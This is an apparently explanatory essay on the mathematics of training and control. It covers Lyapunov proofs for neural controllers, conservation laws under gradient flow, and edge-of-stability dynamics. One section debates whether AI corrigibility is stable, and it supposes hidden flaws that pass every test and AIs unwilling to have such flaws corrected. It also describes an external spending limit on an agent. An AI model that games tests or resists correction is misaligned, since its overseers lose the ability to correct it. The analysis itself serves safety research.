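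Researchers have proved more about small networks that control machines. The state here is the machine's, such as the angles and speeds of a robot arm, and the network's weights stay fixed. The network chooses motor commands based on the state, and the laws of physics determine the rest of f(x). The remaining difficulty is finding a V. There is no general method, and some stable systems with simple equations have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Many researchers therefore train a second neural network to serve as V.

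A trained V may satisfy the conditions at millions of sampled states and violate them between those states, so a separate program has to check the whole region. If it finds a violation, the researchers add that state to the training data and train again. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a type of network that divides the state space into flat-sided cells and is linear within each cell. To confirm that V is positive throughout a cell, the program only has to check its corners. The slopes of V are also constant within a cell, which makes it easier to check that V decreases as the system follows its exact equations of motion.

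Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained the controller and V together in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, but had to use weaker checks for larger systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) presents a controller that keeps an iron ball hovering in a magnetic field. The table lists some of the systems in these works.

| System under neural control | State variables | Result | Source |
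|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | V falls throughout a chosen box; 11 seconds, including the search for V | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Hovering iron ball | 3 | Proof that the ball settles at the desired height | *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* |
| Robot arm with two links | 4 | V falls throughout a chosen box; 53 minutes, including the search for V | Yarbrough and colleagues |
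| Pole balanced on a moving cart | 4 | Proof that trajectories reach and stay in a small region around the target; 21 hours for the check alone | Li and colleagues |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that trajectories never leave one region; 58 hours | Li and colleagues |
| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | No proof; over a million sampled trajectories all reached the target | Li and colleagues |

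The last result is still useful evidence, because if a million randomly chosen starts all succeed, the true failure rate for starts chosen the same way is very probably below about three in a million. But the result is not a worst-case guarantee, and Li and colleagues could often still find states of the three-dimensional drone at which V did not decrease. Such a state doesn't prove that the drone would crash, since a different V might decrease there.

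The number of state variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. Yarbrough and colleagues also certified a ten-variable epidemic model with no controller in 77 seconds. It took far less time than the robot arm because its equations are simpler. They also certified Lorenz's equations, but with ρ = ½, where the heating is so weak that the fluid always comes to rest. Checking whether a network of this type is a valid V is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long on some inputs.

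For random systems, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, look for a function V that is at most 1 at every starting state, at least β at every unsafe state, and falls on average until the system reaches its goal. The system then reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β, which is 99% for β = 100. They obtained complete guarantees for systems with up to five variables. At ten variables they relied on sampling, which shows with high confidence that the conditions hold everywhere except in a small set of states. Sampling gives no guarantee inside that set, which a trajectory might pass through.

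All these results depend on knowing the equations of motion or having a good enough substitute. In a benchmark for *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small neural network approximates the physics of a drone, so a successful proof applies to that network and only approximately to the drone. The proofs also cover a limited range of states. For example, the robot arm's certificate applies only when the arm's joints are within 22.5 degrees of the target position. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes a way to enlarge the certified region after training, but leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

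A V that falls throughout a box doesn't ensure that trajectories stay in the box. One of the test systems that Yarbrough and colleagues certified has the equations

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂

and a box from −10 to 10 in each direction. At the point (9, 9), x₁ is rising at a rate of 72, so the trajectory leaves the box almost immediately, although it later returns and settles at zero. If the edge of the box were a wall, this stable system would hit it. To prove safety as well, an engineer must use a level of V whose whole region fits inside the box, or a barrier certificate.

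### Is corrigibility a basin of attraction?

Some AI safety researchers apply the same vocabulary to the goals of advanced AI. An AI system is *corrigible* if it lets its developers correct it, for example by changing its goals or switching it off. Paul Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that corrigible systems tend to stay corrigible and to improve. If he is right, developers don't need to get an AI's goals exactly right on the first attempt.

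Christiano observes that an agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted copy of what its overseer wants, the distortion will probably persist. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it can still work out that the overseer would want the rough version improved. Many slightly wrong starting points should then lead to the same acceptable result. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps correct themselves, rather than along a balance beam.

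A simple model makes the claim more precise. Let eₙ be the distance between what the AI is disposed to do and what its overseer wants after n rounds of correction. Suppose that each round leaves a fraction k of the old error and adds at most d of new error:

eₙ₊₁ ≤ k eₙ + d

If the error starts at or below r, it stays there forever as long as d ≤ (1 − k)r. With k = 0.8 and d = 0.1, for example, any r of 0.5 or more works. In this model, a broad basin is one where the inequality holds up to a large r. Christiano argues that the AI wants to help reduce the error, which is a reason to expect k to be below 1. The argument doesn't provide a way to measure e, or values for k, d and r. Christiano calls it "not at all formal" and accepts that some small changes to a mind would still lead to disaster.

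Jeremy Gillen disputes the assumption that developers will correct the errors that matter (*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, 2025), because they can fix only the faults they notice. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon reveal leaks and poor handling. After that, progress depends on a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, and Gillen thinks machine learning has no adequate equivalent. Training against a visible fault may teach the system to pass the test without removing the cause.

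In the model, k may be well below 1 for visible errors but equal to 1 for hidden ones. Hidden errors would then add up, reaching 10 after a hundred rounds if each round added 0.1, while every test result kept improving. If the AI couldn't see these errors either, its willingness to help would make little difference. Gillen expects many of them to appear only after the AI has done extensive research, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals.

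A commenter on the essay asked why an AI couldn't report such problems as it began to run into them. Gillen agreed that it could when a change is gradual, but expected many changes to be sudden, as when a person examines a habit and immediately stops endorsing it. The commenter replied that people often take years to change a habit and tend to lose religious faith in stages. Gillen accepted that the comparison with faith was decent and that others can sometimes catch such a process partway. Another commenter argued that a more capable AI could take over more of the correction, so the process need not stop at the limits of human ability. Gillen replied that the dangerous flaws are the ones the AI wouldn't want to correct.

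Christiano discusses a related worry, raised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a principle that produces corrigible behaviour in a weak system might produce extreme behaviour when a much more intelligent system reconsiders it. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than to be a rule that the system examines and might reinterpret. But he concedes that corrigibility acquired through training could fail in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility alone doesn't protect against such failures.

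Another dispute is over how many directions an AI could drift in. A state is stable only if errors shrink in every direction. If they grow by 1% per round in even one direction, they will be 2.7 times as large after a hundred rounds. This condition seems demanding for an AI with billions of weights, but the directions aren't independent. One corrective habit could fix many kinds of error, and training may move the weights in relatively few directions.

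Gillen makes a good case that Christiano's argument is incomplete. Gillen's conclusion that this path is almost guaranteed to fail is less well supported. Gillen reached it by imagining flaws that would pass every test and judging how likely they are, and admits that searching for flaws this way can exaggerate the risk. Researchers could estimate k for some flaws by planting them in a model and counting how many survive each round of correction, but the estimate would not cover kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

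### From a metaphor to a proof

A proof that corrigible systems stay corrigible would need a defined state, known dynamics and a defined unsafe set. For the pendulum, the state is two numbers, the dynamics are two equations, and the unsafe states are those with θ = π. For an AI that helps to design its successors, the state would have to include its weights, its memory and probably the people and tests that decide which changes to accept. No one has equations for how these change together. Nobody can define the unsafe set either, because nobody knows which settings of billions of weights amount to a disposition to manipulate an overseer.

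The dynamics may be the less severe problem, since a proof doesn't need an exact forecast. The pendulum's limit holds for any amount of friction, and a proof about corrigibility could likewise allow for any update that reduces the error by some minimum fraction. But someone would have to show that every permitted update does so. In a version for random systems, updates would have to do so only on average. A monitor could then look for violations, but it would miss errors it can't observe, for the same reason that ordinary testing does.

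Proofs are more practical for limits enforced outside the AI. Suppose an AI agent can spend money only through a payment program, which rejects any purchase that would bring the total above $100. The state is the total spent so far, and the unsafe set is every total above $100. Because the program checks each purchase before it goes through, the total can never enter that set, whatever the agent's weights are and whatever it tries to buy. The proof assumes that the program has no errors and that the agent can't alter it or pay any other way.

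## Quantities that training leaves unchanged

A Lyapunov function limits where a trajectory can go but usually leaves many possible end points. A *conserved quantity*, which keeps its starting value along the whole trajectory, can narrow them down. Gradient flow has conserved quantities for many kinds of network, and in a small enough network they determine the exact final weights.

### A network with two weights

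Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, whose main subject is how to describe a large network by a few averages, use a network with only two weights as their first example. It multiplies its input by w and the result by a, so an input of 1 gives the output u = aw. The target is 2 and the loss is ½(u − 2)². Gradient flow then follows

da/dt = −(u − 2)w

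dw/dt = −(u − 2)a

and the rate of change of a² − w² is

2a(da/dt) − 2w(dw/dt) = −2(u − 2)aw + 2(u − 2)aw = 0.

The difference a² − w², called the *imbalance* of the two weights, therefore never changes. Training ends when aw = 2, and this equation together with the fixed imbalance gives two equations for the two unknown final weights.

If training starts from a = 1 and w = 1, the imbalance is 0. The weights must end up equal, and their product must be 2, so the end point is (1.414, 1.414). From (2, 0.5) the imbalance is 4 − 0.25 = 3.75. Substituting w = 2/a gives a⁴ − 3.75a² − 4 = 0, and the end point is about (2.149, 0.931). Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, solve the same equations for any positive target y and starting imbalance h, provided both weights start positive:

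a² = ½(h + √(h² + 4y²)), w = y/a

None of this requires tracing the path. It does require knowing that training reaches the target, which the equation for the output confirms:

du/dt = (a² + w²)(2 − u)

From both starting points the weights only grow, so a² + w² is always at least 2, and the gap between u and 2 shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2t).

Both networks return their input unchanged at the start of training and double it at the end, but they learn at different speeds. The output initially rises at a rate of 2 for the network that starts at (1, 1) and 4.25 for the one that starts at (2, 0.5). Since a² + w² equals √(h² + 4u²), the network with the larger imbalance learns faster at every value of the output.

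### Why the imbalance stays fixed

Doubling a and halving w leaves the network's output unchanged, as does multiplying a by any other nonzero number and dividing w by it. A change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input is called a *symmetry* of the network. A very small rescaling of this kind moves the weights in the direction (a, −w). The loss is flat in that direction, so the gradient has no component along it. The imbalance a² − w² rises fastest in the same direction. Gradient flow always moves at right angles to it, so training by gradient flow can't change the imbalance. Yang and Ziyin (2025), in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, derive the general result that the gradient is at right angles to the direction of any continuous symmetry.

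The argument resembles Noether's theorem in physics. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that if a system's equations of motion come from a function called a Lagrangian, every continuous symmetry of the system gives a conserved quantity. For example, momentum is conserved because the laws of motion are the same everywhere in space. Gradient flow is not such a system, as Nguyen and Montúfar point out. In gradient flow, a symmetry gives a conserved quantity only if the direction of the symmetry is also, at every point, the gradient of a single function.

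Some symmetries fail this condition. If 2 × 2 matrices replace the two weights, the network has four independent symmetries but only three independent laws. The fourth symmetry is a rotation, and a full turn brings the weights back to where they started. No function can have a slope that always points along the rotation, because it would have to rise throughout the turn and still return to its starting value.

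The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) left open whether all conserved quantities come from known symmetries. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that each smooth conservation law comes from exactly one symmetry, at least for small transformations, but that symmetry may not be a known one. One of their examples is a network with the output w₁e^(2w₂)x. Adding g to w₂ and multiplying w₁ by e^(−2g) leaves the output unchanged, so gradient flow conserves w₂ − w₁². Two earlier methods of deriving conservation laws from symmetries miss this one.

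### Balanced layers and modern networks

Many larger networks also have a rescaling symmetry. They often use ReLU between layers, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the incoming weights of a hidden unit by 3 therefore triples its output, and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 cancels the change. For each hidden unit, gradient flow conserves the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights. Summed over a layer, this means the squared sizes of neighbouring layers keep a constant difference. If all the weights start small, the difference is small too, so one layer can't become large while its neighbour stays small. Specialists call such layers *balanced*.

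*Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) identifies which laws hold for the components of current language models, counting only those that hold whatever the training data. GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, have none, because tripling their input doesn't triple their output. SwiGLU, which many language models now use, multiplies two signals. One of them doesn't pass through a nonlinear function, so its weights can still be rescaled.

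Attention, the component that lets a language model combine information from different positions in a text, has many more conservation laws. Each attention head uses a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, which affect the output only through the product QKᵀ. Gradient flow conserves every entry of QᵀQ − KᵀK, the matrix version of a² − w². The table gives the counts for a head with 128 dimensions.

| Component | What gradient flow conserves | Number of laws |
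|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer | Squared incoming minus squared outgoing weights | One per hidden unit |
| GELU or SiLU layer | Nothing | None |
| SwiGLU layer | Squared outgoing weights minus squared weights of the plain input signal | One per hidden unit |
| Queries and keys of one head | QᵀQ − KᵀK | 8,256 |
| The same with rotary position encoding | Squared size of Q minus that of K, for each pair of columns | 64 |

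Rotary position encoding, a common way to give a model the position of each word, rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on that position. This rotation breaks most of the symmetries. A head's value and output matrices have another 8,256 conservation laws, which the rotation does not affect.

These counts are small compared with the number of weights. In a model 4,096 units wide, the queries and keys of one such head contain about a million weights, and a SwiGLU hidden unit has one law for its 12,288 weights. The two-weight network is an exception because one law and one target determine its final weights. Even with 2 × 2 matrices, Nguyen and Montúfar find that the laws determine how strongly each trained matrix stretches its inputs but allow a family of end points related by rotations and reflections.

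The lists of conservation laws for individual components are better established than any list for a complete language model. Nguyen and Montúfar found a missing step in the earlier proof that the list for attention is complete, and supplied a proof that also covers grouped-query attention, in which several query matrices share one key matrix. They also showed that a component's laws still hold when it is part of a larger network. But the larger network might have further laws, and Tran and colleagues' method doesn't yet extend to stacked layers with normalisation between them.

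### How finite steps and weight decay break the laws

For the two-weight network, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the imbalance by an exact factor:

new imbalance = old imbalance × (1 − η²(u − 2)²)

At (2, 0.5) the output is 1, so a step with η = 0.1 multiplies the imbalance of 3.75 by 0.99, leaving 3.7125. The step still starts at right angles to the symmetry direction, but the points with the same imbalance form a curve, and a straight step leaves that curve. Over all of training the imbalance falls to 3.696, a drop of 1.4%, and the weights end at (2.138, 0.935). At a learning rate of 0.01 the drop is about 0.1%. An imbalance of zero stays zero, so the start at (1, 1) still leads to equal weights.

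Larger steps can make the gradient-flow end point unreachable. At a solution, the largest curvature of the loss is a² + w², which is 5.48 at (2.149, 0.931). Gradient descent can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, because its steps overshoot too far. At η = 0.4 the limit is 5. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, turn this into a bound on the final imbalance, which for a target of 2 is

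|a² − w²| ≤ 2√(1/η² − 4).

For η = 0.4 the bound is 3, and running the steps from (2, 0.5) gives a final imbalance of about 1.99. Their analysis also explains why the imbalance shrinks. The weights drift towards balance while they oscillate, and the imbalance stops changing when the oscillations die out, generally before it reaches zero.

For larger networks, Tran and colleagues use a general bound for stochastic gradient descent, in which the expected drift is at most a constant times the sum of the squared learning rates. With a constant learning rate, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. They trained language and image models with ten seeds per setting, and the drift followed this pattern. The bound is useful mainly for short runs or small learning rates, since it eventually becomes large.

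Nguyen and Montúfar saw this deterioration in a small six-layer language model, which they trained on Shakespeare's plays for 20,000 steps using plain stochastic gradient descent without weight decay. For comparison, they also tracked sums such as QᵀQ + KᵀK, to which no conservation law applies. The conserved differences mostly drifted less than the sums while the model learned to produce recognisable words. In two layers, though, the differences for the value and output matrices drifted less than the sums only during the first 5,000 steps.

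*Weight decay*, which developers often add to keep weights small, also breaks the laws. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In gradient flow with decay strength λ, the equations for a and w gain the terms −λa and −λw, and the imbalance becomes

h(t) = h(0)e^(−2λt).

With λ = 0.1, the imbalance halves about every 3.5 time units. It is no longer constant but is just as predictable, because the decay rate is known in advance.

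Weight decay makes the end point even easier to forecast. With λ = 0.1, every start with two positive weights leads to (1.378, 1.378), where the output is 1.9 because the decay holds it slightly below the target. A forecaster therefore needs to know little beyond the training recipe, whereas without decay they would also need the starting weights, which depend on the seed.

### Momentum and adaptive optimisers

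Language models are rarely trained with plain gradient descent. Many optimisers use *momentum*, where each step follows a running average of past gradients. Each past gradient was at right angles to the symmetry direction at the point where it was computed, but that direction has since changed. According to *Keep the Momentum* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2024), ReLU networks trained with momentum have no conservation laws left, and linear networks usually have fewer than under plain gradient descent. The laws that remain depend on time.

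The remaining laws apply to training with momentum, which is closer to the physics of Noether's theorem because the weights move like a heavy ball rolling with friction. The rotation symmetry gave no law under gradient flow, but with momentum it gives a law in which friction reduces a form of angular momentum at a known rate.

Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models, also divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) approximates Adam with a rule that moves every weight at the same speed and uses only the sign of its gradient. Under this rule, a and w in the two-weight network rise at the same rate, so a − w stays constant instead of a² − w². Training that starts at (2, 0.5) ends at (2.351, 0.851), and the difference stays at 1.5 throughout. Numerical tests in the same paper found no conservation laws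 for larger two-layer linear networks under this rule.

| Training rule, starting from (2, 0.5) | Final a² − w² | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 3.75 | (2.149, 0.931) |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | 3.70 | (2.138, 0.935) |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.4 | 1.99 | (1.797, 1.113) |
| Gradient flow with weight decay, λ = 0.1 | 0 | (1.378, 1.378) |
| Equal-speed approximation of Adam | 4.80 | (2.351, 0.851) |

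Some conservation laws still hold when training uses finite steps and momentum. The last layer of a language model has one row of weights for each *token* (a word or word fragment), which it uses to compute scores that it turns into probabilities. Adding the same numbers to every row raises all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. As a result, training conserves the average of the rows. Points with the same average form a flat surface rather than a curved one, so a straight step along it can't leave it.

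In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) trained a small classifier with twelve optimisers to test this law. Plain gradient descent, momentum and two newer optimisers, Shampoo and Muon, kept the average constant to within rounding error. Adam and five others changed it.

An optimiser can obey one conservation law while breaking another. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that Muon and Shampoo do not keep layers balanced. Muon still recovered a hidden low-rank matrix almost exactly, so good solutions don't require balance.

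### What the laws imply for behaviour

No property of a model's behaviour can be a conserved quantity of this kind, because the laws hold for every possible training set and a developer can choose data that change the behaviour. For example, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses can't be conserved, because training on more examples of refusals would raise it. The same is true of any quantity that depends only on the model's outputs, since some training data can move the model's parameters in a direction that changes it.

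But the conserved quantities can still influence behaviour that the training data leave open. Take a network with two inputs and two pairs of weights,

output = a₁w₁x₁ + a₂w₂x₂,

and train it by gradient flow on a single example, in which both inputs are 1 and the target is 4. If all four weights start at 1, the trained network computes 2x₁ + 2x₂. If the second pair starts at (2, 0.5) instead, the untrained network computes exactly the same function as before, but the trained one computes about 1.69x₁ + 2.31x₂. Both fit the example perfectly. On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, one returns 2 and the other 1.69. No test of the untrained networks' outputs could have revealed this difference, but their imbalances do.

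Models with identical behaviour may also respond differently to further training. If the two-weight network's target changes from 2 to 3 after training, the output initially moves 37% faster from weights (2.149, 0.931) than from (1.414, 1.414). Similarly, two language models that pass the same safety tests might lose their refusals at different speeds during fine-tuning. *Low-rank adaptation*, a form of fine-tuning that trains the product of two small matrices, has its own balance laws. None of these works tests whether imbalance affects refusals, and common optimisers would weaken the laws anyway.

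Kar comes closer to an effect on a language model's behaviour, although the broken law does not cause it. Adam's change to the average row does not affect any prediction if the last layer has its own weights and no weight decay. But dividing updates by recent gradient sizes, as Adam does, makes a model underestimate rare tokens. A token's gradient is large when it appears, so the optimiser reduces that upward correction much more than the many small downward corrections between appearances.

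For RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, Kar derives the ratio of a token's predicted probability to its true frequency when it appears at regular, widely spaced intervals:

ratio ≈ κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

Here κ is the number of steps between appearances divided by the length of the optimiser's memory. At κ = 1 the model assigns the token a probability that is 77% of its true frequency, and at κ = 10 only about 3%. A lower learning rate doesn't change the ratio, but larger batches reduce the underestimate because more of them contain the token. When the token appeared at random intervals and κ exceeded about 2, the underestimate was much larger than the formula predicts. The formula therefore predicts exact probabilities poorly for the rarest tokens. It also doesn't predict how often a model would produce a harmful answer, which may consist entirely of common words.

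A forecaster who knows something about the training data can sometimes prove more. Galley, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026), in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, studied data with a symmetry, such as a set of pictures that includes the mirror image of each one. For typical starting weights and losses such as the logistic loss, the symmetry adds no conserved quantities, though it can add some with the squared error. But if a network treats mirror images alike at the start, gradient flow on such data keeps it doing so.

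The same reasoning suggests a way to preserve a simple kind of fairness. Suppose a language model starts with identical weights for two people's names, and every batch that contains a text also contains a copy with the names exchanged. The two names then receive identical updates, so the model continues to treat them alike. The guarantee also holds with finite steps, momentum and Adam, because they give identical updates to weights with identical histories. It requires setting the starting weights deliberately, since random ones would differ between the names. A single text without its exchanged copy could break it.

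## The average path of gradient descent when its steps oscillate

Gradient flow approximates gradient descent well only while the steps are small relative to the curvature of the loss. In ordinary training, this condition often fails partway through, and the weights begin to jump from side to side. The individual jumps are hard to predict, but the average path of the weights is much more regular.

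### The curvature that a learning rate can tolerate

Take a loss with one weight, L = ½Sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and S is the curvature. The slope is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

new x = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

If the curvature S is below 1/η, x shrinks without changing sign. Between 1/η and 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. Above 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS is less than −1, so x changes sign and grows at every step. With η = 0.02, this upper threshold, 2/η, is 100. At a curvature of 99, the oscillation shrinks by 2% per step. At 101, it grows by 2% per step and is seven times as large after 100 steps. At 110, it grows about 80-million-fold over 100 steps.

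The loss of a real network curves by different amounts in different directions, and its *sharpness* is the largest of these curvatures at the current weights. If the loss were exactly quadratic, training would diverge whenever the sharpness exceeded 2/η. Traditional proofs that gradient descent converges therefore assume the sharpness stays below this limit.

Neural networks routinely violate the assumption. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe a finding that some of them published in 2021. During training, the sharpness tends to rise to 2/η and then stay near that value, yet training doesn't diverge. They call this regime the *edge of stability*. In one example, the sharpness of an image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.01 reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900. The loss then rose and fell over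 short stretches but kept falling over longer ones.

The learning rate alone is therefore enough to predict roughly where the sharpness will level off, provided it rises that far. Researchers have not yet explained why it rises.

### How the oscillation limits itself

Training survives because the curvature changes from place to place, and oscillation moves the weights towards places where it is lower. A loss with two weights is enough to show this. It simplifies an example that Berthier (2026) analyses in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*:

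L = ½y(x² − 1)

The curvature in the x direction is y. With η = 0.02, one step gives

new x = (1 − 0.02y)x

new y = y − 0.01(x² − 1).

1. Suppose that y is 90 and x is close to zero. Any oscillation in x shrinks by 20% per step. Meanwhile y rises by about 0.01 per step, because a higher y lowers the loss.
2. Eventually y passes 100. By the time it reaches 102, the oscillation is growing by 4% per step.
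3. Once x swings beyond 1 and −1, a higher y raises the loss, so y starts to fall. When the swings reach 3 and −3, it falls by 0.08 per step.
4. After y drops below 100, the swings shrink. When they are smaller than 1, y rises again and the cycle repeats.

The same thing happens in a network with many weights. Let w̄ be the average position of the weights, u the direction of highest curvature, and x the present displacement along u. The gradient at the displaced position is approximately

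∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The middle term changes sign with x, so it makes the weights jump back and forth and roughly cancels over two steps. The last term has the same sign on both sides because it contains x². Since ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest, this term moves the weights slightly towards lower sharpness at every step, and doubling the size of the swings quadruples this movement. This feedback is called *self-stabilisation*. It also explains why a high learning rate made the weights a and w of the earlier network more balanced, since the sharpness at its solutions is lowest when the two weights are equal.

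### Central flow

Even with one oscillating direction, the exact swings are very sensitive to the starting state. With several, they influence one another and often become chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore average over them. The average of x is zero, which removes the middle term of the gradient, but the average of x² is not. If σ² stands for that average, the average path follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

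with time measured in steps of gradient descent.

Only σ² is unknown, and it can be found without following any swings. At the edge of stability the sharpness stays near 2/η, so on the average path its rate of change, ∇S · dw/dt, should be zero. Solving for σ² gives

σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/|∇S|².

These two equations are the *central flow* for one oscillating direction. In the two-weight example, at the average position x = 0, y = 100, the loss has a slope of −½ in the y direction and the sharpness has a slope of 1, so σ² = 1. The central flow therefore predicts swings with a mean square of 1, which keep y at 100.

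Geometrically, the equations remove the part of each movement that would raise the sharpness above 2/η, so the average path moves along the boundary of the region within this limit. If gradient flow would lead back inside the region, σ² becomes zero and central flow becomes gradient flow again. When several directions are at the limit, a matrix replaces σ², and finding it requires solving a small optimisation problem at every moment.

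The loss never rises along the central flow, so it is a Lyapunov function for the average path even while the measured loss jumps up and down. The measured loss is higher than the loss along the central flow by σ²/η on average, because the weights lie on the sides of a valley while their average lies near its floor. In the two-weight example, the loss is −50 at the average position and 0 at both ends of the swing, and the difference of 50 matches σ²/η = 1/0.02.

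The central flow also separates two effects of the learning rate. Doubling the rate from 0.02 to 0.04 makes the weights move twice as fast and halves the permitted sharpness from 100 to 50. Two runs that differ only in learning rate can therefore take different paths and produce different networks.

### How closely it matched

Cohen and colleagues tested central flow on six kinds of small network. Three classified images (a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer), and three learned a sorting task (an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model). For each network, the researchers started gradient descent, central flow and gradient flow from the same weights. Central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent throughout, while gradient flow moved much farther away. Central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations, and its outputs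 generally matched those of the network trained with gradient descent.

Central flow matched gradient descent less closely at higher learning rates. In one comparison, its predicted output for a test picture was visibly off, although its predicted loss curve was still accurate. Very high learning rates sometimes made gradient descent diverge in the middle of a run, which never happened under central flow. Large gradient spikes and network components with sharp corners, such as ReLU, also caused errors. Central flow was often less accurate with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than with squared error.

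Forecasting with central flow requires the exact starting weights, all the training data, and more computation than the training itself, and no theorem gives the size of the error in advance. Each forecast also covers only one starting point. If a tiny disturbance at the start sends two copies of a network into different valleys, as Kwok and colleagues observed, each copy presumably has its own central flow. The level of the sharpness is much easier to forecast, since that requires only the learning rate.

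### Following the oscillation itself

By design, central flow leaves out the cycle of self-stabilisation. Two models from 2026 put it back.

In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) treat two consecutive weight settings as the ends of a rod. The weights jump from one end to the other, but the rod's midpoint, length and direction change slowly enough for ordinary differential equations to describe them. Rod flow therefore predicts the weights at each end of a swing as well as their average. On a simple two-weight loss, the ends of the rod closely matched the real steps. Among neural networks, rod flow was more accurate than central flow for a convolutional network and somewhat less accurate for two other networks. The comparison began only after training had settled at the edge of stability, and later work showed that this first version of rod flow could not follow the turbulent period before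 that.

That stretch is the main subject of *Edge Flow*, by Marion (2026). Edge flow has three equations, for the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size. The last of these is

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x,

where one step of gradient descent takes η units of time. The oscillation needs time to grow, so the sharpness overshoots the limit before the push towards flatter regions becomes strong enough. Edge flow reproduces this overshoot, the fading oscillation of the sharpness that follows, and the accompanying spikes in the loss. Central flow shows no overshoot because it stops the sharpness exactly at 2/η. Edge flow is also fairly cheap. Its coarsest version costs about three times as much as gradient descent.

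The larger the oscillation is when the sharpness crosses the limit, the smaller the overshoot. In the two-weight example, if x is 10⁻⁸ when y passes 100, y climbs to about 104 before it turns back. If x is 10⁻⁴, y reaches only about 103. Marion simulated a small network with edge flow and found that a larger initial oscillation reduced both the overshoot and the loss spike. Marion suggests that a little noise along the sharpest direction could make large training runs more stable, but has not tried this at scale.

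In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) find that rounding errors keep the oscillation from dying out completely during the long approach to the limit. The computer introduces an error each time it stores the weights, which was around 10⁻⁸ in their experiments. When their model left out these errors, it predicted that self-stabilisation would start later than it did. The number of digits the computer keeps therefore affects when the first instability occurs, but not the level at which the sharpness settles.

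### When the average should be accurate

The original derivation of central flow is informal, and its main support is that experiments agree with it. Berthier looked for conditions under which the agreement should become exact. The analysis uses a loss shaped like a steep valley with a gently sloping floor, where a small number ε sets the slope of the floor. Gradient descent then has three separate timescales. The weights cross from one side of the valley to the other at every step, a cycle of self-stabilisation takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these timescales are roughly 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε approaches zero, the fluctuations shrink and gradient descent approaches central flow.

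Berthier describes the result as a conjecture with strong supporting evidence, because the method doesn't prove convergence or bound the error. The method also assumes that the average path stays within the permitted region. In one artificial example, nothing disturbs the weights sideways, so the oscillation becomes extremely small and the sharpness rises far above the limit. When self-stabilisation finally begins, it is so strong that training diverges. Berthier suspects that central flow always needs some sideways disturbance, which rounding errors can supply.

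The analysis also predicts when the fluctuations should persist. With one direction at the limit, the cycle can settle to a constant size, and in neural networks it usually does. With two directions at the limit, the weights generally have to oscillate in both to control both curvatures. But at any moment the weights oscillate along a single line, so that line has to keep turning and the fluctuations persist. Berthier observed this pattern in a small image classifier, where the fluctuations faded while one direction was at the limit, then grew and persisted after a second direction reached it.

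Regis and Chewi's unification connects these accounts through a function of two weight settings, called the edge coupling:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

Wherever all the slopes of A are zero, gradient descent either stays still or alternates between w and w′ forever. In the two-weight example, the only alternating pair has x = 1 and x = −1 with y at 100. Rod flow and central flow both follow from A. Rod flow averages over the jumps from side to side, while central flow also averages over the slower cycle of self-stabilisation. To check this, Regis and Chewi took a network with two directions at the limit and averaged rod flow's description of the oscillation over increasingly long periods. The distance between this average and central flow's description fell from 0.69 for a single step to 0.06 for 250 steps, on a scale where values near 1 mean very different.

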